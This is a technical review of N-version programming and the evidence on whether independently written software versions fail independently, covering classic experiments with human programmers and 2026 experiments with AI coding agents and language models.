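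Bishop calls this error masking. He notes that the launch interceptor problem uses many "or" operations and could be something of a worst case, in which masking can make coincident failures ten or a hundred times as frequent as independence predicts. That effect is large enough to explain the overall excess that Knight and Leveson found. It doesn't easily explain the failures of their most closely related programs, such as versions 8 and 20, which failed together about a thousand times as often as predicted, or the mistakes that several programmers shared.

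Testing can widen the differences in difficulty between inputs. Suppose testers in the earlier example find nine-tenths of the faults that cause failures on ordinary inputs, so θ for those inputs falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. If the testers overlook the same hard inputs as the programmers, θ for the hard inputs stays at 0.5. A single version now fails with probability 0.0051 instead of 0.0060, but two versions still fail together with probability 0.0025. If one version fails on an input, the probability that the other also fails has therefore risen from 0.42 to 0.49.

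There is some evidence that testing works in this way. Bishop reports that in the KFK experiment, which used three versions of a reactor shutdown program, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing did. Testers usually judge a program by its specification, so they are unlikely to notice what the specification omits. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the earlier models to programs that improve through debugging, and examines the trade-off between making versions more reliable and possibly making them less diverse.

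Influences that reach all the teams during a project can break the assumption of independent development. Suppose two isolated teams each have a 0.3 chance of mishandling a particular input, so that both get it wrong with probability 0.09. The project manager then sends both teams the same explanatory e-mail. There is a 50% chance that the e-mail is clear, in which case neither team makes the mistake, and a 50% chance that it is slightly misleading, in which case each team has a 0.2 chance of making it. Each version now fails on this input with probability 0.1, and both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. This is twice the 0.01 that independence would give, even for a single known input, because both teams received the same e-mail. It is still much lower than the 0.09 without the e-mail.

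Salako and Strigini argue that isolating the teams as strictly as possible, which is the usual advice, may not produce the most reliable system. Communication between teams may make one version more likely to fail when another does, but it can also make each version less likely to fail, and the system's reliability depends on both. Boeing had treated complete isolation and no diversity at all as the only choices. Salako and Strigini think two versions whose developers talk to each other could be better than either option.

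### Two development methods

If programmers who work in the same way find the same inputs hard, a manager might make them work differently. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to cover this forced diversity. Suppose one team must use method A and the other method B, where a method might include a programming language, a design technique and a way of testing. Each method has its own population of likely programs and therefore its own difficulty function, θA or θB.

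For a single input x, the two versions still fail independently, and both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). The average over all inputs is E[θAθB]. The covariance of θA and θB measures whether they tend to be high on the same inputs:

Cov(θA, θB) = E[(θA − E[θA])(θB − E[θB])] = E[θAθB] − E[θA]E[θB].

Rearranging this as before gives

P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

If the two methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance is the variance of θ and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. But a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, a version written with A and one written with B will fail together less often than independence predicts.

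Suppose that each method has θ = 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0.001 on the rest, as in the earlier example, but that the hard inputs for A are not the hard inputs for B. On 2% of inputs, one method has θ = 0.5 and the other 0.001, and on the remaining 98% both have 0.001. The versions then fail together with probability

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.98 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000011.

That is less than a third of the 0.000036 that independence predicts and about 1/230 of the 0.0025 for two versions written by the same method, even though each version alone is exactly as reliable as before.

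The benefit depends heavily on keeping the hard regions apart:

| Share of B's hard inputs that are also hard for A | Probability that both versions fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0025 | 70 times higher |
| Half | 0.0013 | 35 times higher |
| One in 10 | 0.00026 | 7 times higher |
| One in 100 | 0.000036 | The same |
| None | 0.000011 | About 3 times lower |

If the two methods were independent, one in 100 of B's hard inputs would also be hard for A, because 1% of all inputs are hard for A. Two methods could therefore differ on 90% of their hard inputs and still fail together much more often than independent methods would.

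Negative dependence does occur. In a follow-up to the PODS project, Bishop found faults in two programs that affected similar functions with yes-or-no outputs. One fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so they could never cause failures on the same input. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from experimental data. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it was positive in the Knight–Leveson data and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. They describe the latter experiment as rather contrived and see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

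### What forced diversity guarantees

Even if nobody knows how θA and θB are related, mixing methods carries one mathematical guarantee. The square of any number is at least zero, so for every input

(θA − θB)² ≥ 0.

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

θAθB ≤ (θA² + θB²) / 2.

This holds for each input, so it also holds for the average:

E[θAθB] ≤ (E[θA²] + E[θB²]) / 2.

The left side is the probability that a mixed pair fails together. On the right, E[θA²] is the probability that two versions written by method A fail together, and E[θB²] is the probability for two written by method B. A mixed pair is therefore no more likely to fail together than the two same-method pairs are on average. The two sides are equal only if θA and θB agree on every input that occurs. If a manager has no reason to prefer two A versions to two B versions, one of each is the better choice.

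This guarantee does not imply that mixed pairs fail independently. Variance in each method's θ makes same-method pairs fail together more often than independent versions would, and the inequality shows only that a mixed pair is no worse than the average of the two same-method pairs. Two programming languages might leave programmers with exactly the same trouble with angles near 180 degrees, and a mixed pair would then meet the guarantee and still have the full 70-fold excess.

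A mixed pair can also be worse than the better of the two same-method pairs. If programs written by method A fail on 1 input in 1,000, those written by method B fail on 1 in 10, and all inputs are equally hard, a mixed pair fails together on 1 input in 10,000, while two A versions fail together on 1 in a million. This can happen even when the two methods have the same average failure rate. Suppose θA is 0.2 for half of the inputs and 0.1 for the other half, while θB is 0.3 for the first half and 0 for the second. Both methods have an average failure rate of 0.15, but two A versions fail together on 2.5% of inputs and a mixed pair on 3%.

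Managers seldom have such figures when they choose methods, so Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, compared forced diversity with letting each team choose for itself. They looked at the probability that both versions are faulty. This is a worst-case measure, because two faulty versions may still fail on different inputs. Suppose method A produces a faulty program 20% of the time and method B 80%. If the manager requires one of each, both are faulty with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If each team tosses a coin between the methods, each program has a 50% chance of being faulty, and the probability that both are is 0.25. The teams would have to choose the better method more than two-thirds of the time to beat the forced mixture. Forced diversity is therefore good protection for a manager who doesn't know which method is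 better, but one who knows that A is better could reduce the probability to 0.04 by using it twice.

Littlewood and Miller found that larger systems that work as long as any one version does should spread their versions as evenly as possible over the available methods, other things being equal. With five versions and three methods, a 2-2-1 split is better than 3-1-1.

Under majority voting, a mix of programs written by different methods can be less reliable than three copies of the same program. Suppose there are three methods, A, B and C, and that all programs written by a given method fail on the same 1% of inputs and no others. A vote among three versions from one method fails on that 1%. Now suppose the methods' failures overlap in pairs, so that 0.5% of inputs are hard for only A and B, another 0.5% for only B and C, and another 0.5% for only A and C. Each version still fails on 1% of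 inputs, but a vote among one version from each method fails on all three groups, or 1.5% of inputs.

### The limits of the models

Estimating θ for even one input would require many programs written separately to the same specification. Knight and Leveson had 27, but a commercial project usually has two or three. As Littlewood and colleagues note, an engineer therefore can't calculate the variance for a new project and add it to the product of the failure rates. The models show the likely direction of the independence formula's error, but not its size.

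Assuming that versions fail independently can greatly understate the failure rate of the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three versions that run once a second and each fail on 1 input in a million. If the failures are independent, a majority vote will go wrong in about one hour out of 100 million. Without that assumption, the probability of a failure within an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Showing by experiment that the dependence is small enough to ignore would require measuring coincident failures at rates too low for direct testing to be practical.

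Both models also describe averages over all the programs that might have been written. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, distinguish this from predicting how a specific pair will behave. In the four-program example, two randomly drawn versions fail together on 37 inputs in 10,000. But programs 2 and 3 fail on exactly the same 85 inputs in 10,000, while programs 1 and 4 never fail together. Eckhardt and Lee compared judging their result by a single pair to calling a coin biased after two heads.

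The Knight–Leveson programs varied in the same way. Popov and colleagues class the 54 cross-university pairs that never failed together as negatively correlated. But for programs with low failure rates, a million inputs are too few to distinguish negative correlation from independence.

Even the averages are hard to apply to another project. Popov and colleagues calculated that a pair with one program from each university failed together about 30 times as often as independence predicts, and about 1/64 as often as a single program failed. Used as rules of thumb, these ratios give different forecasts. If both groups of programmers had written programs 100 times as reliable, the first ratio would imply about one joint failure in a billion inputs and the second about one in 10 million. Popov and colleagues know of no theory that favours either ratio.

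## What did later experiments with human programmers find?

Later experiments mostly supported both parts of the Knight–Leveson result. Researchers who tested for independence usually rejected it, but voting still made failures rarer than with a single version. Estimates of how much rarer range from a factor of 2 to 20,000. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers counted and how many faults they removed before counting.

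### Twenty programs that had to spot broken sensors

In 1985 NASA sponsored an experiment in which 20 teams at four universities each wrote a Pascal program for the same navigation instrument. The instrument has eight accelerometers on the four triangular faces of half an octahedron. Each program had to identify the failed sensors and estimate the vehicle's acceleration from the rest. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Knight and Kelly, who had been on opposite sides of the earlier dispute, were both co-authors.

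Each of the 20 programs went through 75 acceptance cases and 1,196 certification cases, and then ran on 920,746 more inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports that seven of the programs never failed, and that as many as eight failed on the same input. It lists 21,173 coincident failures of two versions and 372 of three or more. The NASA group, like Knight and Leveson before it, rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

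It is less clear how much voting helped. Bishop says that a three-version vote failed only 4 times less often than an average single version. The failure rates that Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, give for the same programs imply a factor of 30, and Cai and colleagues estimate 80 to 330. One reason for the spread is that the benefit depended heavily on the state of the sensors. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, list the results separately for six states:

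| Sensors that had already failed | Does another fail during the test? | Failures per million, average single version | Failures per million, three-version vote | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 73 | 17 | 4 times |
| 0 | yes | 472 | 140 | 3 times |
| 1 | no | 38 | 18 | 2 times |
| 1 | yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| 2 | no | 83 | 17 | 5 times |
| 2 | yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

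If all six states count equally, the overall improvement is a factor of about 13, because the last row dominates both averages. In an aircraft whose sensors seldom fail, the improvement would be closer to the factor of 2 to 5 found in the easier states.

The benefit also depended on which three programs were voting. Bishop reports that 60% to 80% of the possible groups of three masked every failure, depending on the operating mode. But one group in ten reduced failures by 20% or less, and those groups contained a high proportion of similar faults.

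Two of the faults that caused many coincident failures were unlike each other. Both were in the module that decides which sensors to trust, where a mistake makes the program use too many sensors or too few. Bishop explains that either mistake tends to cause wrong answers when a sensor's status changes, so the two programs failed in bursts at the same times.

### The same task seventeen years later

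In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the program again, this time in C instead of Pascal and from a corrected specification. Cai and colleagues ran the finished versions on 100,000 random inputs, and 30 of the 34 never failed. Version 29 failed 2,760 times, version 34 failed 1,351 times, version 22 failed 618 times and version 32 failed twice.

Two versions failed together on 57 inputs, and three never did. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure counts would predict about 63 coincident failures. A test like Knight and Leveson's would therefore have found no evidence against independence. But the individual pairs behaved very differently:

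| Pair | Coincident failures expected under independence | Coincident failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |

Versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as expected, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together. The excess and the shortfall happened to cancel out in the total.

The sensor states explain most of the excess. Versions 22 and 34 both failed mainly when a sensor broke down during the test. Calculating the expected number of joint failures separately for each sensor state and adding the results raises the total from 8 to about 23.5, close to the 25 that occurred. Eckhardt and Lee's model describes this effect. Version 29 failed only in unusual combinations of sensor problems, where version 22 rarely failed.

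Cai and colleagues conclude that a three-version vote was between 900 and 20,000 times as reliable as a single version. These figures are too high. Their simplest calculation, which gives about 15,000, divides the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three. This counts each failure in only one group, but the pair of versions that failed together belongs to 32 groups, since any of the other 32 versions could be the third member. Counting all 32 gives an improvement of about 450 times, which is still far larger than in the NASA data. Most of the Hong Kong programs had no known faults left, so few groups contained two versions that could fail together.

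### Counting faults instead of failures

Avižienis, Lyu and Schütz drew a more favourable conclusion from their study, *In Search of Effective Diversity* (1988). Six teams each wrote a program for landing an aircraft automatically, each in a different programming language. The researchers found 93 faults, only two of which appeared in more than one program. Bishop traces both to the way the project was run. Part of the specification was illegible, and one team failed to act on a change to it.

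The UCLA critics of Knight and Leveson had relied on this study, but a count of shared faults can't show whether failures were independent. Knight and Leveson also point out that the study's published papers contain no failure rates.

The study was too small to show whether the versions failed independently in any case. According to Knight and Leveson, it simulated use with 1,000 inputs. If each of the six versions had failed on 1 input in 1,000, independent failures would have produced an average of 0.015 coincident failures across all 15 pairs in the whole test. If pairs had failed together ten times as often, the average would have been only 0.15. The researchers would probably have seen no coincident failures either way.

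Lyu and He (1993) later developed the method further in a flight-control project at the University of Iowa and Rockwell. Bishop reports that seven of the 12 versions he examined had no known faults after a first acceptance test, and eleven had none after a second. Since only one version was still faulty, no two could fail together, and every possible group of three gave the right answer. This result is excellent for reliability, but it can't be used to test whether versions fail independently. The versions that had passed only the first test were more informative. A vote among three of them was about 13 times as reliable as one version on average, or 58 times if the voting system could also correct a program's errors while it was running.

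### Thousands of programs for one problem

A test of independence needs many programs that are reliable but still fail sometimes. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, found 36,123 programs written to one specification on the Online Judge, a programming contest website that Revilla had set up at the University of Valladolid. The programs were written for the "3n+1" problem, which forms a chain of numbers by starting with a whole number, halving it if it is even or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd, and repeating until the result is 1. Each program receives two numbers and must find the longest chain that starts from a number between them.

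In his doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), van der Meulen extended the analysis to about sixty contest problems. He used only each programmer's first attempt, because later attempts by the same person tended to have similar faults, and he excluded programs that failed on every input. He ran the rest on a set of inputs, usually 2,500 or 10,000, and calculated how often two randomly chosen programs would both fail. To see what happens as programmers get better, he then removed the least reliable programs step by step and repeated the calculation.

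The more reliable the programs were, the further the benefit of a second version fell short of what independence predicts. Pairs of unreliable programs failed together about as often as they would if their failures were independent, but even an independent second version makes failures only ten times rarer when each program fails on 1 input in 10. For reliable programs, van der Meulen found that a second version made failures about 100 times rarer on average. If failures were independent, programs that each fail on 1 input in 10,000 would give a 10,000-fold improvement.

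A simple case shows why the benefit can reach a ceiling. Suppose 1 programmer in 100 makes a certain mistake, which causes failures on a fraction f of all inputs, and every other program is perfect. The probability that a single version fails is 0.01 × f. Two versions fail together only if both programmers made the mistake, so the probability is 0.01 × 0.01 × f. A second version therefore makes failures 100 times rarer. Reducing f makes single versions more reliable but doesn't change this benefit, which grows only if fewer programmers make the mistake.

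The 8,069 wrong first attempts at the "3n+1" contest problem fell into 1,012 groups, each failing on a different set of inputs. Only a few groups contained many programs, and van der Meulen found that a few faults largely determined which inputs were difficult.

The contestants were mostly between 18 and 25, and their programs were small. The website also told them whether their answers were wrong, which is not how professional programmers usually find their mistakes. Evidence about professionals is more limited. Van der Meulen describes a study by Ilir Gashi of bug reports for four commercial and open-source database servers. Very few of the bugs affected more than one product, and none caused failures in more than two. This is encouraging, although bug reports include only the failures that somebody noticed. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts had less encouraging results with nine commercial packages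 for processing seismic data. Even with identical data and settings, software errors made the packages disagree in the first or second decimal place, and the disagreements were not random.

### Are three ordinary versions better than one good one?

Hatton accepted that versions do not fail independently, but thought they could still be worth the money. He argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that three versions of ordinary quality could be more reliable than a single version written with the best available methods. As Littlewood and colleagues summarise it, he compared the factor by which three-version voting improves on the reliability of an ordinary single version with the factor by which the best methods improve on it. If voting gives the larger improvement, a developer who can afford three versions should write them.

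In the Knight–Leveson data, a vote among three versions failed 19 times less often than an average single version. To beat the vote, one carefully made program would have to be more than 19 times as reliable as the average. That would have required a development process whose typical program was about as good as the average of the best 15 of the 27 versions.

Littlewood and colleagues report that Hatton also expected diversity to become more worthwhile as reliability targets rise. This is true only if voting helps good programs more than it helps bad ones. They examined the idea by removing the worst programs from the Knight–Leveson data one at a time, to imitate a better development process:

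| Worst versions removed | Failures per million, average single version | Failures per million, three-version vote | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 37 | 19 times |
| 4 | 191 | 26 | 7 times |
| 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 times |
| 15 | 17 | 0.2 | 92 times |

The improvement from voting fluctuates but generally increases as the weaker programs are removed, as Hatton expected. With all 27 programs, the vote was 19 times as reliable as a single version, but independent failures would have made it more than 600 times as reliable. With the 12 best, the improvement was 92 times, compared with at least 20,000 times if failures had been independent. The versions were still far from independent, and the shortfall grew even while the benefit of voting increased.

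The NASA data suggest the opposite. Voting helped by a factor of only 2 to 5 in the four sensor states where the programs were most reliable, and by factors of 12 and 64 in the two where they were least reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that better programs may gain more or less from voting, and that nobody can reliably predict which. They acknowledged that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. The NASA comparison is especially weak because a sensor failure makes the task harder without changing how well anyone wrote the program.

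Another objection to Hatton's argument is that the money for two extra versions could instead improve the first one. The two experiments with the navigation instrument give a rough idea of how much this might help. A typical Hong Kong program failed on 0.14% of inputs. For the NASA programs, Knight and Leveson give 0.6% and Cai and colleagues 6.9%, so the Hong Kong programs were between 4 and 50 times as reliable. Voting achieved a comparable improvement in the NASA experiment. Cai and colleagues credit the better specification, better training and a more orderly process. But the Hong Kong teams were also larger and used a different programming language, and the two sets of test inputs contained different mixtures of sensor problems, so the comparison can't show how much any one change helped.

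Bishop offers a calculation that makes the choice look less stark. Suppose each version has a probability p of containing no faults, independently of the others. The probability that at least two out of three versions have no faults is

p²(3 − 2p).

If p is 0.5, this is also 0.5, so the extra versions don't improve the odds. If p is 0.9, the risk of not having two faultless versions is about 3%, compared with a 10% risk that a single version is faulty. If p is 0.99, the risk falls from 1% to 0.03%. Diversity therefore helps most, in this calculation, when the developer already writes good programs. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that two faulty versions always defeat the vote, but in practice they may fail on different inputs. Bishop concludes that diversity should supplement careful quality control, not replace it.

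### Forcing teams to work differently

Requiring separate teams to use different programming languages has helped only a little in preventing shared mistakes. When Van der Meulen compared pairs of contest programs in C, C++ and Pascal, pairs in different languages were slightly more reliable than pairs in the same language.

He found one striking difference between the languages. A Pascal programmer who wants to repeat an instruction for every number from m to n writes almost exactly that, and hardly anyone got it wrong. In C and C++, the programmer separately specifies the starting value, the condition for continuing and the size of each step, and contestants made many different mistakes. Otherwise the types of mistake were similar, and C and C++ are closely related, so using these three languages was a fairly weak form of forced diversity.

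Other experiments used languages that differed more from each other. Bishop's review finds that strongly typed languages such as Ada and Modula-2, whose compilers reject many kinds of inconsistent code, seemed to lead to fewer faults, while low-level assembly language led to the most. But the choice of language, which doesn't stop a programmer from misunderstanding the task, made little difference to how often versions shared faults or how well the programs worked after acceptance testing. In the KFK reactor experiment, three teams used three languages, and two of the three programs still had the same fault in 10 cases.

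The six-language study required programs to be written in different languages, but its specification limited their diversity by prescribing both the basic algorithms and the intermediate results that a voter would compare. Knight and Leveson thought the remaining differences were mostly superficial, such as how the programs passed data between their parts. Some of this restriction is hard to avoid, because programs with very different designs may have no intermediate results in common.

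Researchers also tried giving teams different specifications. Kelly and Avižienis (1983) wrote three for the same task, one in ordinary English, one in a notation for program design and one in a formal specification language. The 18 resulting programs failed on an average of 27% of the test inputs, and a three-version vote failed on 20%. This is a small improvement for so much extra work, though the inputs may have been deliberately difficult and nobody tested whether the programs failed independently.

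Teams in the PODS reactor project used two specification methods and two languages, but all seven remaining faults came from the original requirements, and these methods and languages could not supply information the requirements lacked. Bishop adds that separately written specifications may not mean the same thing, and then correct programs will disagree. He expects that most projects would do better to choose one good specification method. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, looked at the wider range of methods for making versions differ and concluded that existing knowledge did not support any strong general recommendations.

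### What the teams had in common

Bishop identifies the common specification as the main source of shared faults in the early experiments. Specification faults often survived testing, as they did in the KFK project. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a similar pattern in another set of results from twenty programs. Of the 61 distinct faults in these programs, seven occurred in similar form in several programs, one of them in as many as 14. Most were trivial and easy to find by testing. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

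The NASA teams had particular trouble with their specification. They asked an average of 150 questions each, and the organisers kept correcting the specification while the teams worked. In the Iowa and Rockwell project, teams asked an average of only 11 questions each. The coordinator sent every correction to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it. Bishop reports that no specification-related faults remained after acceptance testing. This is good evidence that a clear specification and careful communication can remove an important cause of shared faults.

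Even so, a better specification didn't prevent every shared mistake. The Hong Kong teams had the corrected version of the NASA document, but some repeated mistakes that the American students had made in the 1980s. Eleven of the 20 NASA teams and four of the 34 Hong Kong teams forgot to keep only the lowest 12 bits of each sensor reading, as required. The most common mistakes in both projects concerned the display, although it was one of the easiest parts of the program and the specification described it clearly. Thirteen Hong Kong versions set the display mode incorrectly. Cai and colleagues suspect programmers paid less attention to the display because it seemed simple and unimportant.

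Acceptance tests can also be a shared source of faults. When researchers later reran the PODS project, they found a fault in all the original, supposedly perfect programs. The programs had passed because the acceptance test was wrong. An AI audit could have a similar weakness if researchers choose all their interpretability methods by how well they perform on the same test models.

Using separate teams does not protect against a mistake in the specification, because programs that follow it correctly will all do the same wrong thing. Bishop therefore suggests that it may be better to introduce diversity at a higher level, by using systems that provide protection in different ways. A nuclear reactor, for example, can have shutdown rods, water containing boron and a concrete containment building. The building will still provide protection if a mistake in the requirements makes the shutdown software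 useless.

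## Do programs written by different AI systems fail independently?

AI systems can write dozens of versions of a program cheaply, which removes the main practical obstacle to testing independence. In 2026 Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students, and the agents' programs did not fail independently either. Nearly all the coincident failures came from 18 programs that failed on the same 419 inputs, even though models from several companies had written them in three programming languages.

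### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it edit files, run programs and correct its own mistakes. The researchers used five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with a total of 23 models, and asked each model to write the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust. Each of the 69 attempts started with the exact text of the original launch interceptor specification, 15 examples and the function for comparing decimal numbers. The prompt did not suggest an algorithm.

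Forty-eight versions passed the 200 acceptance cases. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 never produced the required program, 5 produced one that crashed and 4 produced one that gave a wrong answer. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post comparing the two experiments, points out that the agents had no chance to repair these rejected programs.

The researchers then ran the 48 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a new reference program. Twenty-seven versions, including all 11 from Codex, never failed. The worst of the other 21 failed 10,469 times. The average was 387 failures, compared with about 700 for the students' programs.

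If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs. They did so on 429 (z = 29.2), or 3.7 times the expected number, whereas Knight and Leveson found ten times the expected number for versions written by students. This count treats an input the same way whether two versions fail on it or eighteen, so the lower ratio doesn't establish that the AI versions are closer to independence than the students' versions.

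Sixteen of the 21 faulty versions failed on exactly the same inputs. This follows from the published pair counts. The 21 versions form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both versions had identical failures, which is possible only if sixteen versions all matched and two others matched each other. The other published figures fit exactly if two more versions failed on the sixteen's 419 inputs as well as on others of their own, and if the separate pair failed together on 10 further inputs. In the 1986 experiment, no more than eight versions failed on the same input.

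The results for each language show the same 419 inputs:

| Versions | Number | Coincident failures expected under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |

Combining the languages raises the expected number, because there are many more pairs, but adds only 10 inputs to the observed number. The excess therefore looks smallest for the whole group.

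### The wrong circle

Ron and colleagues traced most of the shared failures to two of the program's 15 conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should check this by finding the smallest circle that contains the points, but many versions used the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the points form a triangle with an angle larger than 90 degrees, in which case the circle through all three is too big. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through all of them has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that they do not fit in a circle of radius 6.

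This is a mistake in geometry, so it produces the same wrong answers in any programming language. Changing the agent didn't prevent it either. Of the 158 pairs of faulty versions from different agents, 87 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent. The sixteen versions with identical failures must have come from all four agents that produced faulty programs, since sixteen versions from only three agents would form more than 34 same-agent pairs.

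The models may share the mistake because they learned from much of the same text, which the researchers list as a possible influence. It may also be a mistake that anyone could easily make on this problem. At least one student in 1986 used a circle formula that failed when the three points lay in a line. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

The researchers attribute the shared faults to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, in which versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle from the other side and got different answers close to 180 degrees. Some of the students had also gone wrong there. The explanation fits the circle fault less well, because whether three points fit in a circle has only one right answer.

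The two conditions apply the circle test to points some distance apart in the list. The Rust versions never failed on another condition that applies the same test to consecutive points. This difference remains unexplained, though error masking may be part of the reason. A list contains more consecutive triples than spaced ones, so a mistake about one triple is more likely to be hidden by another triple that really is too spread out.

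### How much did voting help?

The researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of those groups were safe before any vote took place. Two faultless versions always outvote a third, and 27 of the 48 versions were faultless. The number of groups with at least two faultless members is

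(27 × 26 / 2) × 21 + (27 × 26 × 25 / 6) = 7,371 + 2,925 = 10,296.

That leaves 7,000 groups in which two or three members were faulty. Voting hid every failure in 1,548 of them, or 22%, and the other 5,452 groups failed at least once.

The fall in the average also depends heavily on the worst version, which contributes 218 of the 387 failures. Without it, the average would be about 173 for a single version and 123 for a group of three, so voting would make failures only 1.4 times rarer.

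Voting removed nearly all the failures that affected one version at a time, but it did little to reduce the shared ones. On each of the 419 shared inputs, 18 of the 48 versions (37.5%) were wrong, and a vote among three versions chosen at random was wrong 31% of the time. If the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million instead of 131. Assuming independence would therefore have overstated the benefit by a factor of about 400, compared with just over 30 for the 1986 programs.

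Voting did protect against an unlucky choice. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, whereas a developer who relied on one version might have picked the one that failed on 10,469. This supports Hatton's view that multiple versions can be worth having even if they do not fail independently. A developer who investigated each disagreement, instead of accepting the majority answer, would also have found the circle fault quickly, because 30 of the 48 versions were right on all 419 inputs.

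The experiment took one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so it can't show whether a model that chose the wrong circle would do so again. It also used only one specification, and a different problem might have no such trap, or several. Newer models have since replaced many of the ones tested.

### More problems and repeated attempts

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers some of these gaps with a larger experiment. It used 224 programming-contest problems, excluding those that AI programs nearly always or almost never solved. Each of twelve models wrote five programs per problem for every combination of five languages and three prompts. One prompt simply asked for a program, another asked for step-by-step reasoning first, and the third asked for an unconventional solution.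 The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests.

They first measured structural diversity, which is how differently the programs were written. Their measure, CodeBLEU, compares the wording, grammatical structure and flow of data in two programs, and is close to 1 if they are nearly identical. Pairs of C++ programs by the same model averaged 0.76, and pairs by different models averaged 0.55. Changing the prompt altered the score by only 0.02 or 0.03. Programs by different models differed mostly in surface wording and less in underlying structure.

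Behavioural diversity, the second measure, is whether programs fail on different tests. For each pair of programs, the researchers calculated a z statistic like Knight and Leveson's from the number of tests that both failed. The average was 2.04. This is high, because two programs that fail exactly the same tests score only 3 on the ten ordinary tests that each problem had (√(T − 1) for T tests). About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than would be expected if they failed independently.

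The average score rose to 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, and the researchers concluded that failures coincide more on difficult inputs. This comparison is less convincing because some or all of the increase may come from the larger number of tests. Each problem had about 21 edge-case tests, and with that many, identical failures would score about 4.5.

Voting produced a small improvement. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, a vote among three 90%, and a vote among five 91%. The researchers also calculated how much of the improvement expected under independence the vote had achieved:

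(reliability with voting − average reliability alone) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability alone).

This was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, compared with 0.27 and 0.24 when one model wrote all the programs. Using different models clearly helped, but no combination was as reliable as the best model alone. The strongest pair of models reached 97%, and one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 98% without voting.

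Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. One problem was to work out which values on a grid were connected. For this problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same basic mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the layout. Brilliant and colleagues had found that different mistakes can cause failures on the same inputs, whereas here one kind of mistake caused failures on different inputs. Programs that seem diverse in testing may therefore still share a weakness.

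### Pairing an AI program with a human one

A related study found that combining AI and human programs often worked better than combining two of the same kind. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, took three contest problems, including the "3n+1" problem that van der Meulen and Revilla had used, and compared thousands of old human submissions with programs by 14 language models. They considered pairs that fail only if both programs do, and divided the average failure rate of a single program by that of a pair:

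| Problem | Failure rate of an average single program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 times better | 3,345 times | 6,342 times | 10,000 times |
| Factovisors (does one number divide the factorial of another?) | 1 in 100,000 | 212 times better | 119 times | 407 times | 100,000 times |

Two AI programs drawn from the same pool failed together more often than independence predicts, but some mixed pairs failed together less often. In the 3n+1 problem, at an average failure rate of 5 in 100,000, pairing AI programs in C++ with AI programs in Java made failures about 44,000 times rarer, compared with 20,000 times under independence. In some groups of programs, a human and an AI program also failed together less often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller had shown that such negative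 dependence was possible. It arises in the human–AI pairs because people and models found different inputs hard. On one set of 3,725 inputs to the 3n+1 problem, about 43% of human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5% of programs by commercial models.

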